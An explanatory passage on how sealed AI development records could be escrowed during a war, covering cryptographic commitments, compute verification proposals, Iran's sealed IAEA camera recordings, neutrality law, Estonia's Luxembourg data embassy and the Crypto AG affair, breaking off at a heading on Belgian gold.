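# Who could hold sealed AI development records during a war: neutral custodians and split keys

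## What is escrow of AI development records, and why would a state agree to it?

Escrow means depositing something with a third party, who may release it only when agreed conditions are met. House buyers use it for money, and companies that depend on a supplier's software use it for source code. In arms control, a state that had agreed to limit its AI development would deposit sealed records of what its developers did, and a rival could read them later, on terms both had accepted beforehand. This would matter most if a war kept inspectors out.

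Suppose two rival states agree to cap the computation used to train any AI model, and each sends inspectors to the other's data centres. Two years later they go to war. The inspectors go home, but the data centres keep running. When the war ends, each government wants to know what the other trained during it, and the answer may decide whether the agreement resumes or an open race begins. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that satellites and spies can reveal the broad shape of a country's computing infrastructure but give no reliable view of individual computations.

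The better evidence lies in the development records. Logs record which jobs ran on which chips, and when. Training data are the texts, images and other material a model learned from. Checkpoints are copies of an unfinished model that developers save at intervals during training. Compute accounts record the total work the chips did. An inspector could load one checkpoint, repeat a stretch of the training on the recorded data, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. She could also compare the declared jobs with the amount of work implied by the building's power consumption, because a gap would suggest a hidden job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of check and notes that they create a problem, because somebody has to store the training data, which may include medical files or classified intelligence.

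Here, the recorded state is the one whose AI development the records describe, and the inspecting state is the rival that wants to check them. In a mutual agreement, each party is both. A check after a war works only if the records are unaltered, still exist, and stayed secret during the war, when they would have given the enemy a guide to the recorded state's AI programme. Cryptographic tools that meet one of these needs may not help with another.

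### Hashes, commitments and encryption

A cryptographic hash function is a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash, usually 256 or 512 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given hash, or find two files that share a hash. For an n-bit hash, the first takes about 2^n attempts by brute force and the second about 2^(n/2). At 256 bits, even the second takes about 3 × 10^38 attempts.

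A commitment uses a hash to fix a record's contents without revealing them. The recorded state joins a log to a long random number, hashes the two together and publishes the result. Years later, it hands over the log and the random number, and the inspecting state repeats the calculation. A match shows that the log is the one the recorded state committed to. Without the random number, an enemy could guess the contents of a simple log. If the log held only the number of chips in use, for example, the enemy could hash every number up to a million and look for a match.

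A commitment does not preserve the record. A 256-bit string cannot contain terabytes of training data, so if the data are destroyed, the inspecting state has nothing to compare the string with. A commitment also does not guarantee that the record is true, because it fixes whatever the state wrote down. Harack and colleagues warn that an escrow whose contents nobody samples could be "some kind of lie" that goes undetected for a long time.

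Encryption turns a record into ciphertext, a scrambled file about as long as the original, which anyone with the key can turn back into the record. A state can therefore send ciphertext abroad without revealing its contents, as long as no unauthorized person gets the key. The key must also survive, because nobody can recover the record without it. A custodian, meaning whoever holds the sealed records or part of the key, cannot tell from the ciphertext whether it contains real logs or random noise. To detect a false deposit, someone has to decrypt it and compare the contents with the earlier commitment.

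### Designs that leave the records at home

Commitments alone can still accomplish a lot. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Philippe, Glaser and Felten addressed a deadlock between the United States and North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites and weapons, but North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would become a target list if talks collapsed. The researchers proposed that North Korea commit to the whole declaration at the start and then reveal it site by site as negotiations advanced.

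The scheme uses a Merkle tree, which gathers many commitments under a single hash. Each point on a grid over the map of North Korea is assigned a leaf of the tree. The points are one minute of latitude and longitude apart, which gives 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points. Each leaf holds a commitment either to the details of a site or to the absence of one, and an outsider cannot tell which. The state hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one top hash remains, which is the only part of the tree it publishes.

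To reveal a site, the state hands over the site's details and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, and the other side recalculates the path to the top. The coordinates of a point fit into 18 binary digits, so the path has 18 steps and the proof needs 18 hashes of 256 bits each, or 576 bytes in total. The proof reveals nothing about any other point. North Korea probably has only 100 to 200 sites to declare, so nearly all the leaves are empty.

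The tree also helps to check whether a declaration is complete. If the United States thinks it has found an undeclared site, it names the coordinates, and North Korea proves whether the corresponding leaf contains a site. Inspectors visit later if it does, and otherwise carry out a special inspection. A leaf can also have layers, so that the state first reveals a facility's type and location and gives the number of warheads only shortly before a visit.

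When records accumulate over years, each commitment can include a random number from an outsider, which proves that the state made the commitment after that number existed. Each new commitment can also include a hash of the last one, so that the state cannot rewrite an earlier period undetected. Hash functions weaken with age, and researchers have produced two different PDF files with the same hash under an older function, SHA-1. Philippe and colleagues therefore suggest combining several functions, perhaps one that each side trusts, so that the combination stays secure as long as one of them does.

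AI records would fit easily into such a tree, with a leaf for each training run or each day of logs. Philippe and colleagues call their scheme an escrow, but it needs no third party. North Korea can keep the declaration and give everyone else a hash, which is enough for missile sites because inspectors eventually visit and count the missiles. But a training run that ended three years ago leaves no such site, only a finished model that its owner can copy or hide. Most of the evidence about the run is in its logs, data and checkpoints, and would be lost with them.

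Recent designs for AI data centres divide the material in much the same way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that hash the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The inspecting state receives the hashes, while the recorded state stores the traffic for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya describes a fuller system in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In that system, the inspecting state can pick hashes at random, long after the event, and demand the matching data. The recorded state feeds the data into an isolated computer system inside its own facility, which reports little more than whether the data comply. The recorded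 state fails the check if it cannot produce the data or if the data do not match the hashes.

The draft treats physical security as a prerequisite, which means somebody must watch who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Once the inspectors leave, the hashing equipment is unguarded on enemy territory. Earlier hashes keep their value, but later ones are much weaker evidence. Escrow would not fix this, because a custodian who preserves evidence still cannot vouch for what a state produced with nobody watching.

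### Why a state would refuse to deposit its records

One of the main properties Cankaya lists for his system is that confidential data never leave the monitored facility, "not even in encrypted form". He assumes that the inspecting state's government and all its companies work together, with the best hacking capabilities in the world, to steal the other side's models, code and training data. Against such an opponent, a deposit abroad looks reckless, because once a copy of the ciphertext exists elsewhere, the recorded state can never be sure of getting it back. A rival that obtained a copy could keep it for years, until it stole a key, bribed a custodian or found a flaw in the cipher. Losing a checkpoint is also worse than losing a declaration of missile sites, because whoever decrypts a late checkpoint has a working model, or most of one, rather than a description of weapons.

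Narrower records also carry risks. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, Daley (2026) points out that routine compliance reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that patterns of chip outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. Because sealing protects the data only while the seal holds, the state whose records are stored also has to consider what a rival could infer from them with future AI systems.

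The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give this worry a general form. In their model one state may arm and the other monitors it. The arming state will refrain from secret cheating only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

In this inequality, τ is the chance that monitoring detects a secret effort to arm in a given period, λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in that period, and k is the cost of the effort. S is the total gain from keeping the deal. W is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it has the new weapon, V is what it gets if its rival catches it first, and δ is the weight both sides give to the next period. The left side is what a state stands to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it hopes to gain.

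As an invented example, suppose cheating costs almost nothing, λ is 0.1, and W − V is four times S. Then τ must be at least one third. If W − V is eight times S, τ must be at least about 0.78. The more a weapon would shift the balance of power, the closer the monitoring has to be. This makes agreements on advanced AI harder if governments believe it could be decisive.

Closer monitoring also gives the inspecting state information that would help it in a war. A deal therefore needs enough openness for the inspecting state to trust it, but not so much that this state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its word. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They find it in Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes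 by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow the regime.

### Why a state might agree anyway

A state that holds the only copy of its records can refuse to show them, delete them or lose them. Iran has already refused to show nuclear inspectors recordings from their own cameras, which it kept on its soil. Under Cankaya's rule, a missing record counts as a failed check, but that rule would be hard to apply after a war because a missile may really have hit the archive. A government that had trained a forbidden model would have reason to claim such a hit, and the inspecting state could not tell from the missing records whether it was dealing with that government or with one that had kept its promise and really lost its archive.

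Cankaya discusses a peacetime version of this problem. A mismatch may come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flips a bit, and deterrence weakens if a cheat can count on the innocent explanation. He proposes an investigation under rules agreed in advance, which must find either technical error or malice. It is difficult to see how investigators could reach such a finding if the building had been destroyed. His design also assumes that a cheat wants to stay hidden, but a government at war may be willing to refuse openly and accept the diplomatic consequences. A second copy held by another party would address much of this, because the evidence would then survive a bomb or a deletion order at home.

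A state that complied with an agreement may gain the most from escrow. By 2002 American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iraq was still pursuing prohibited weapons, and Coe and Vaynman describe that conclusion as resting almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was known to be good at concealment, so the absence of direct evidence surprised nobody. Iraq had no such weapons, though it planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, and the invasion came in 2003. A sealed archive might not have prevented it, because the American government would have asked whether the archive was complete, and an archive alone cannot prove that. Still, a government that has kept an agreement but cannot prove it is in danger, and a deposit that survives the war gives it some evidence.

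A deposit also suits the recorded state better than immediate disclosure does. Harack and colleagues observe that the inspecting state generally wants a short delay between an activity and the check, since a violator benefits in the meantime, while the recorded state may prefer a long delay because it eases fears about security. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a sealed deposit is meant to raise the chance of detection without adding to what the rival knows during the war. This stretches their model, in which a state learns of cheating in the next period. Detection after a war deters less, because the cheater has had years to use the result. Daley similarly objects that any regime that detects a prohibited run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Deposited records could help two governments decide whether to resume an agreement, but they are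 a poor substitute for inspectors who can still do their work.

A state might also agree to escrow because giving up control of its own records would get it access to its rival's. Daley thinks that even limited mutual monitoring is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly. A government that expected to win the race outright would have little reason to join, whoever the custodian was.

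### Who could hold the records, and how custody could fail

Several recent proposals come close to third-party custody, but they don't provide for a wartime archive. The closest is the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe. A third state or an international institution would control it, two rival states would monitor it, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave without both rivals' consent. But the centre is meant for examining data, and the procedure ends with verified deletion of the sensitive material. Each rival might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the centre's memory without the other's consent, for fear that a physical attack would expose its secrets. That precaution is reasonable in a facility that only checks data, but in an archive it would let a state erase the evidence against itself.

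Cankaya's sample rules for an agreement between the United States, China and others would require parties to commit all checkpoints to at least one independent governing body, which would receive fingerprints, not the models themselves. Daley imagines a jointly governed secretariat that receives narrowly specified records or reports of chip use. Baker and colleagues consider five ways to make stored data safer. An agreement could exempt small data owners, let owners keep their own logs, shorten the storage period (perhaps to days), require encrypted storage in a secure data centre or the owner's country, or store only a random sample. None of the five involves a neutral custodian, and a storage period of days would be useless in a war that lasted years. These are all researchers' proposals and bind no government, so most of the evidence about custody must come from other fields, such as nuclear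 inspection, wartime deposits of valuables and working schemes for guarding cryptographic keys.

The recorded state could hold its own records, as Cankaya prefers. The alternatives are a neutral state, an international organisation, or several custodians who each hold part of a split key, so that none of them can open the records alone. The ciphertext and the key can also be kept in different places. If the ciphertext goes abroad and the key stays at home, the records can survive a bombing and the recorded state can still refuse to open them. If the key goes abroad and the only ciphertext stays at home, the state can destroy it. If both go abroad, the state can no longer block the opening of the records. Its protection then depends on the custodians and on the release condition, which is the event or decision that obliges them to open the records. The files may be too large for some of these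 arrangements.

Custody can fail in three ways. An untrustworthy custodian can leak the records, open them early or withhold them from a state entitled to see them. A government or an occupying army can force an honest custodian to do any of these things, and Harack and colleagues assume that a host state can always seize a facility on its territory. Finally, a fire, an attack or neglect can destroy the ciphertext or the key. Protecting against one of these dangers may increase another. Extra copies make it less likely that the records will be destroyed, but they also give a thief or an army more places to find them. Requiring every custodian to consent makes the records harder to open early but easier to lose by accident. In an example Harack and colleagues give from the licensing of AI chips, five sites each hold a key and all five keys are needed, so the destruction of one site blocks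 every future licence.

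## What happened when Iran kept sealed inspection data on its own soil?

In February 2021, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, agreed that the agency's cameras would keep recording at Iranian nuclear sites, but that the recordings would stay in Iran, sealed and unwatched. This is the closest real precedent for a state holding the recorded evidence about itself. The arrangement was followed by an act of sabotage, the collapse of the agreement behind it, and two wars.

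### The bargain of February 2021

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Its ordinary safeguards agreement, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, gives inspectors access to the sites where it produces and stores nuclear material. The 2015 deal also let the IAEA monitor more of the programme, including the workshops that make parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step. In December 2020, Iran's parliament ordered the government to end the extra monitoring.

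Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, went to Tehran and reached an agreement two days before the cut-off. In the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), he described it as a temporary technical understanding that was compatible with the new law and would last up to three months. The annex stayed secret, so outsiders know the terms of release mainly from Iran's account. According to *Iran, IAEA Reach Monitoring Agreement* (Davenport, 2021), Iran's atomic energy organisation said it would hand over the data in return for sanctions relief, and would erase them if the sanctions were not fully lifted within three months.

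The agency wanted to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what has happened to material and equipment. An inspector who has watched a workshop without a break knows how many centrifuge rotors it made and can ask to see each one. After a month's break, she has to allow for the possibility that rotors made that month are in use somewhere else. Iran gained a bargaining chip because it could threaten to erase the recordings if Washington delayed.

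The deadline passed in May with the sanctions still in force. Iran apparently did not carry out its threat, since the agency later counted data going back to February among the stored material. On 24 May the two sides agreed to keep storing the data until 24 June. Grossi wrote to Iran a week before that date to ask what would happen next, but the IAEA reported on 25 June that Iran had not replied. No agreement covered the recordings for the next eleven weeks.

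The cameras may have kept running, but their memory cards and batteries need replacing at least every three months. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021) pointed out in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that the date for doing so, 24 August, had passed. On 12 September Grossi struck a new deal in Tehran. The IAEA reported the same day that inspectors could replace the storage media, which would remain in Iran under the seals of both parties. A seal does not stop anyone from opening a container, but it shows afterwards that somebody has, so neither side could open the store without leaving evidence for the other.

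Grossi said that once the parties restored the nuclear deal, the agency would have all the information and "there will not have been a gap", according to The Iran Primer's *Iran, Nuclear Watchdog Reach Deal on Monitoring*. Albright and colleagues thought serious gaps had probably already opened, particularly in the record of centrifuge manufacturing. Nobody could settle the question without watching the recordings to see whether they were complete.

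### The missing recording unit at Karaj

One of the monitored sites was a workshop at Karaj, north-west of Tehran, that made rotor tubes and bellows, two of the main parts of a centrifuge. An attack damaged it in June 2021, and Iran blamed Israel. The agency had four cameras there, which Iran removed and did not let inspectors see until 4 September. The attack had destroyed one camera and severely damaged another, while the other two appeared intact, as Bloomberg reported in *Nuclear Monitors Say Surveillance Gear Missing in Iran* (2021). The agency recovered data from three cameras and sealed the data without viewing it. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing from its remnants.

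An unnamed official of Iran's atomic energy organisation said the attack had destroyed the storage device along with the camera, and demanded to know why the IAEA had done nothing to prevent the sabotage, according to Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*. When asked whether the device could have vanished in the attack, Grossi answered, "We have doubts about that", and called its disappearance very strange, according to Khera (2021), in *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data*.

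Either man could be right. A blast that wrecks a camera can wreck its memory card too, though it would probably leave some fragments. But Iran had held the remains for at least two months before any inspector saw them, so the presence or absence of fragments proved little. The agency could not show that Iran was lying, Iran had no way to clear itself even if it was telling the truth, and the same doubt would arise if an AI archive were bombed.

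The missing unit probably held only a few weeks of recordings. The Iran Primer dates the agency's last access to its equipment to 25 May, so if inspectors changed the card on that visit, the unit covered only the time between then and the attack. A longer gap followed because Iran refused to let the agency install new cameras at Karaj until its security and judicial authorities had examined the old ones, which it suspected the saboteurs had used. Inspectors serviced the equipment everywhere else between 20 and 22 September, but Iran turned them away from the Karaj workshop on the 26th. The IAEA protested that this broke the agreement made two weeks earlier.

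Grossi called it absurd to suppose that the cameras had played any part in the attack, but he gave way on procedure. Under a deal the IAEA announced on 15 December, the agency lent Iran a sample camera that Iranian officials could analyse while inspectors watched, and Iran let new cameras into Karaj before the end of the month. By then Karaj had gone about six months without working cameras, and the agency could not be sure that the workshop had made nothing in that time.

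In its report of 9 June 2022, the IAEA conceded that it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge about rotor tubes and bellows. It could still check whether anything Iran later declared was consistent with the remaining recordings.

### The cameras come down

The recordings stayed sealed. In April 2022 an Iranian envoy in Vienna repeated that the agency would not see them until the nuclear deal was back in force, according to Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*. On 8 June, Iran asked the agency to remove all the equipment it had installed under the deal. Over the next three days inspectors removed 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor at the Natanz plant and a flow meter at a heavy-water plant, and stored everything at the sites under agency seal. Iran was also preparing to install more centrifuges of a type that spins uranium ten times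 faster than its first model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022), so the record of centrifuge production stopped just as it became more important.

Grossi said that if the cameras went back up within three to four weeks and the stored data remained under seal, the IAEA might still be able to check Iran's declarations against that data. A longer break would call for much stricter measures. The cameras did not go back up, and by September more than twelve weeks had passed, the IAEA noted.

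In its November 2022 report, the IAEA said that even if Iran released the sealed recordings, inspectors would have to compare them with Iran's declarations to establish that the data were intact, complete and accurate. Iran would have to supply all its related records, and the agency would have to test those through additional inspections. Even then, the agency would have considerable difficulty accounting for the months since June, when no equipment had recorded anything. It could build a new baseline for future monitoring, but it could not exclude the possibility that Iran's activity had changed greatly during those months.

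In May 2023 the IAEA put cameras into workshops at Isfahan that make the same parts. The IAEA (2023) still listed the recordings from 2021 and 2022 among the things it would have to verify if Iran returned to the deal. In September 2025 the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and could not restore it. It traced the loss to the removal of the equipment in June 2022.

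### Two wars and an accusation

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attacks before the fighting stopped on 24 June. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. As a result, the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge about the enriched uranium itself, which inspectors had been able to verify until the attacks began.

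The bombs may also have destroyed some of the sealed recordings. In June 2022 inspectors had stored cameras and their data at the Tehran Research Centre and at two workshops in Isfahan. The 2025 attacks hit a building at the Tehran centre and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan, and destroyed two buildings at Karaj. It is not publicly known whether the recordings were in any of these buildings, or were still at those sites three years later. No public account has come to light of Iran releasing them or of anyone checking whether they survive.

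After the war, Grossi called the charge that the agency's data had enabled the attacks an "absurd narrative" and said the agency shares confidential inspection information with no state, Iran International reported in *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The agency could not have leaked the sealed recordings, because it had never watched them. But its inspectors had visited the enrichment plants regularly until days before the attack and knew what was installed there. Grossi could offer only the agency's assurance that it had kept this knowledge confidential.

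A second war began on 28 February 2026, and Israel and the United States again struck nuclear sites. In June, Iran and the United States signed an interim accord that opened 60 days of talks. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Grossi maintained the accord obliged Iran to admit inspectors, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to do so. Grossi's first aim was to find out whether the seals on nuclear material were still intact, because they could not serve as evidence until someone inspected them.

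By November inspectors had reached only the Bushehr power station. The agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack it again. It also insisted that nobody should disclose, misuse or exploit information about its programme, according to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. A state that fears another attack and the misuse of its information is unlikely to send more evidence abroad, whatever the truth about the earlier data.

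### What would a copy abroad have changed?

Iran's custody of its own records caused only part of the damage. Under the terms Iran had announced, it never had to give the agency the recordings, because the sanctions stayed in place. A scrupulous custodian in another country, bound by the same terms, would also have kept them sealed, and might even have had to erase them in May 2021, when the three months ran out.

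The permanent loss also had little to do with where the recordings were kept. Iran stopped the recording because the wider deal had broken down, so there was no later footage to store anywhere. The same is true of the six months at Karaj and of any secret workshop where the agency never had cameras. In an AI agreement, the equivalent would be a data centre operator disconnecting its logging equipment when war breaks out.

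Iranian custody did create three problems. Iran could threaten to erase the recordings, the agency could not test Iran's account of the missing unit, and an attack on a workshop could also destroy the recordings of it, which were kept next door. Even storing the recordings elsewhere in Iran would have reduced the last risk. Taking an encrypted copy out of the country each time inspectors changed the memory cards would have largely solved all three problems.

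A neutral custodian would not have saved the last few weeks of recordings at Karaj, because they existed only inside the camera. The camera would have had to transmit as it filmed, which would have required a permanent data connection out of a centrifuge workshop in a country that already suspected the cameras of helping saboteurs. Designers of an AI archive would face the same trade-off. The more often a data centre sends out encrypted records, the less it can lose in one strike, but each transmission gives attackers another opening and the state being recorded another reason to refuse.

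Iran might well have refused to let a foreign custodian hold a copy. Its parliament had just ordered an end to the extra monitoring, and its threat to erase the data gave it leverage only while it held the sole copy. Grossi may have had to choose between recordings sealed in Iran and no recordings. A foreign custodian that held encrypted recordings without the key could at least have answered the later accusation better than he could, because it couldn't have read them. It would still have had to convince Iran that nobody had stolen the key.

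The Iranian case was in some respects easier than an AI archive would be. The agency's own devices made the recordings, and Iran could not open the cameras without the agency's agreement, according to an Iranian spokesman quoted by IRNA in 2021. An AI developer, by contrast, would write many of its own logs. The Iranian recordings were also on memory cards small enough to carry in a pocket, and footage of a workshop is worth far less to a thief than a working AI model.

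In another respect the Iranian case was harder, because only Iran was inspected. Iran would not get sealed American recordings in return for its own, only the lifting of sanctions, which the United States could withhold. If two states had each deposited records, both would have a reason to open them after a war, as long as each still wanted to know what the other had done.

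## Could a neutral state hold the records during a war?

A neutral state stays out of a war, so both sides can in principle keep dealing with it. Iran's sealed recordings had no copy abroad, and a neutral state could have kept one. States at war have long trusted outsiders with embassies, messages and money, with mixed results.

### What the law of neutrality promises

The main treaty on neutrality in land warfare is the 1907 Hague *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons*, whose text the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes. Its first article makes neutral territory inviolable. Belligerents may not move troops or supplies across it, and the neutral state must not let them. If the neutral state resists by force, the belligerent may not treat that as a hostile act. If the neutral state restricts arms exports or the use of its telegraph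 cables, it must apply the same restrictions to both sides.

An army that raided an archive on neutral soil would therefore break the law, but armies have invaded neutral states before. Germany invaded neutral Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, and invaded both again in 1940 along with the Netherlands, whose government archives held the only original of the 1907 convention.

The convention does not mention stored data, or property that a belligerent leaves with a neutral. Its closest rules are about communications. A belligerent may not build a wireless station or similar apparatus on neutral soil to communicate with its forces, but the neutral may let it use existing telegraph and telephone cables. By analogy, a neutral could let a state at war keep sending encrypted logs over ordinary internet cables, as long as the enemy could do the same. The enemy could more easily object if that state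 had built its own private link, especially if the state's army ran the data centre.

Checkpoints cause a harder problem, because a deposited model is also a backup. Suppose bombing destroys every other copy of a model that a country's army relies on, and the country asks the neutral state to return its deposit. The ICRC text does not require a neutral to stop exports of arms or anything else useful to an army. But lawyers generally read that article as covering private trade, so a neutral government that returned the model itself would have a weaker legal case. The enemy would also have a military reason to destroy the archive if it expected the neutral to return the model. An escrow agreement would therefore have to forbid withdrawals during the war.

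The convention also applies only if every belligerent is a party to it, though many lawyers regard its main rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they signed. Even so, the law of neutrality protects only the territory where the archive stands, so a separate treaty would have to give the inspecting state a right to see the records and the recorded state a promise that they will stay sealed.

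### Protecting powers and the Swiss dispute with Russia

When two states break off relations, each may ask a third state, called a protecting power, to represent its interests in the other's country. The protecting power passes messages, looks after embassy buildings, helps stranded citizens and, under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, may visit prisoners of war. Switzerland has the longest experience in this role. It held about 200 such mandates during the Second World War, and it has represented the United States in Iran since 1980. During the Falklands War of 1982, it acted for Britain in Argentina, while Brazil acted for Argentina in Britain.

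A protecting power can hold archives. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, a state that withdraws its diplomats may entrust its embassy, including the archives, to a third state that the host country accepts. So there is precedent for a neutral state holding one belligerent's papers with the other's consent. Unlike a protecting power, which keeps those papers from the enemy, an escrow custodian would have to show them to the enemy once the release condition was met.

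A protecting power also needs the continuing consent of both sides. In 2022 Ukraine wanted Switzerland to represent it in Russia. Russia refused, saying that Switzerland had lost its neutral status by joining the European Union's sanctions. The Swiss government had adopted them after a brief hesitation and under international pressure, according to Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative*. The Swiss Federal Council maintains in its account of the *Neutrality Initiative* that a neutral Switzerland may take part in sanctions. Switzerland was stricter about weapons and refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine, but this did not satisfy Russia, which objected to the sanctions.

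On 27 September 2026, Swiss voters rejected the initiative to write stricter neutrality into the constitution. The vote against it was 70.1 per cent, with a majority against in every canton, according to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026). Moscow had urged the Swiss to vote for it, as The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin* reported. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said afterwards that Switzerland would remain neutral and decide on sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

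That last point would matter to a government choosing a custodian. The initiative would have allowed Switzerland to sanction a belligerent only if the United Nations had done so, apart from measures to stop others evading UN sanctions. The United States, China and Russia can each veto UN sanctions, so in practice Switzerland could not have sanctioned any of them during a war. As things stand, none of the three can know in peacetime whether Switzerland would sanction it in a war. Most Swiss voters evidently value the freedom to impose sanctions, and the Swiss had good reasons to use it against Russia, but it makes Switzerland less predictable as a custodian.

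A protecting power that loses one side's trust gives up its mandate, but a custodian in that position would still have the records. If the treaty let an aggrieved state take its deposit back, a state that had cheated could remove the evidence by starting a dispute with the custodian. Without that right, a state might have to leave its most sensitive files in a country it had come to regard as hostile. The two sides could name a successor in advance, though moving an archive during a war would be dangerous. They could also keep the decryption key somewhere else, so that a custodian that turned hostile would have only encrypted files it couldn't read.

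### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Estonia runs much of its government online and wants it to keep working even if an attack destroys the servers at home. In June 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of important data there, an arrangement both countries call a data embassy. The plan covered ten priority databases, including the treasury's information system and the registers of pensions, businesses and identity documents, according to GovInsider, a news site on government technology. The location of the servers was to stay secret. Monaco opened a similar facility in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

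Luxembourg's bill to approve the agreement, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), includes the full text. Luxembourg rents the rooms to Estonia, which owns the equipment. No Luxembourg official, soldier or police officer may enter without the approval of Estonia's representative. The agreement presumes approval if a fire or another emergency requires immediate action.

Luxembourg's authorities may not search or requisition the premises, and its courts may not seize them to settle a debt. The stored data count as Estonian state archives and have the same protection. Estonia may encrypt its communications however it likes and send storage devices by diplomatic courier. Luxembourg must guard the premises as well as it guards its own premises. Three arbitrators settle disputes between the two governments, and the president of the International Court of Justice can appoint them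 if the governments fail to. Either government can end the agreement with 24 months' notice.

Estonia's data centre in Luxembourg is not legally an embassy, and the Vienna Convention does not apply to it, according to the bill's explanatory memorandum. All its immunities come from the bilateral agreement, and Luxembourg's law applies to anything the agreement does not cover. Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, therefore overstated its status when he said of the premises, "it's our territory, our jurisdiction" (Euronews, 2019). Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* explains that Estonia wanted a special treaty because nobody knew whether a host country would protect servers as it would a consulate, and Estonia did not want to be the first to test this in court.

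If nobody can identify Estonia's authorised representative when the agreement ends, Luxembourg must protect the data like its own archives and give them only to a legal representative of Estonia. If an occupying power set up a government in Tallinn, Luxembourg would have to decide whether that government qualified. Neutral Sweden faced a similar choice in 1940, after the Soviet Union had annexed the Baltic states. It gave the Soviet Union gold that Estonia and Lithuania had deposited in Stockholm, and compensated the two countries only in the 1990s.

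Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg shows that a state will put vital records in another country if the legal terms are good enough. But Luxembourg holds the data for Estonia alone. Estonia may change, delete or withdraw the data whenever it likes, and its rivals have no rights under the agreement. In an escrow, the state whose records are held would have to give up the power to delete or withdraw them. The inspecting state would need its own seal on the door to show whether anyone had entered, even a fire crew. It would also need the right to start an arbitration, which the Luxembourg agreement reserves for the two signatories. Since a war can easily outlast 24 months, no notice period should be able to run out before the fighting ends.

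Luxembourg would not be neutral in the war Estonia has most reason to fear, because both countries belong to NATO and the European Union. Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept* lists two of the reasons Estonia chose Luxembourg: it is a trusted ally, and its state-owned data centres can keep running through unplanned faults. Being an ally would be a drawback for an escrow, because a rival would not want its opponent's ally to control the evidence.

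### Crypto AG and the trouble with neutral equipment

Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss canton of Zug, sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, many of which did not want to buy such equipment from a great power. The Soviet Union and China were never customers. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that American and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two services had the machines weakened so they could read customers' messages, including Iran's. Germany sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the operation going until 2018.

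A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found later in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the foreign ownership since 1993. The company belonged to foreign agencies and held no deposits, so the affair is weak evidence that the Swiss state would betray its duty as a custodian. But it shows that a foreign agency can corrupt a supplier in a neutral country without the cabinet's consent, and that the country's intelligence service may find out and not report it.

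An archive today would need disks, processors, network equipment and software from many companies, a good number of them American or Chinese. A state can partly protect its records by encrypting them at home on its own machines. A hostile agency that had rigged the custodian's servers could then copy the encrypted records but not read them. The risk is greater if the custodian holds a key, because a rigged key-storage device would repeat the Crypto AG operation almost exactly. Before trusting such a device, both governments would want to take it apart and test samples from the same production line.

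### The Belgian gold

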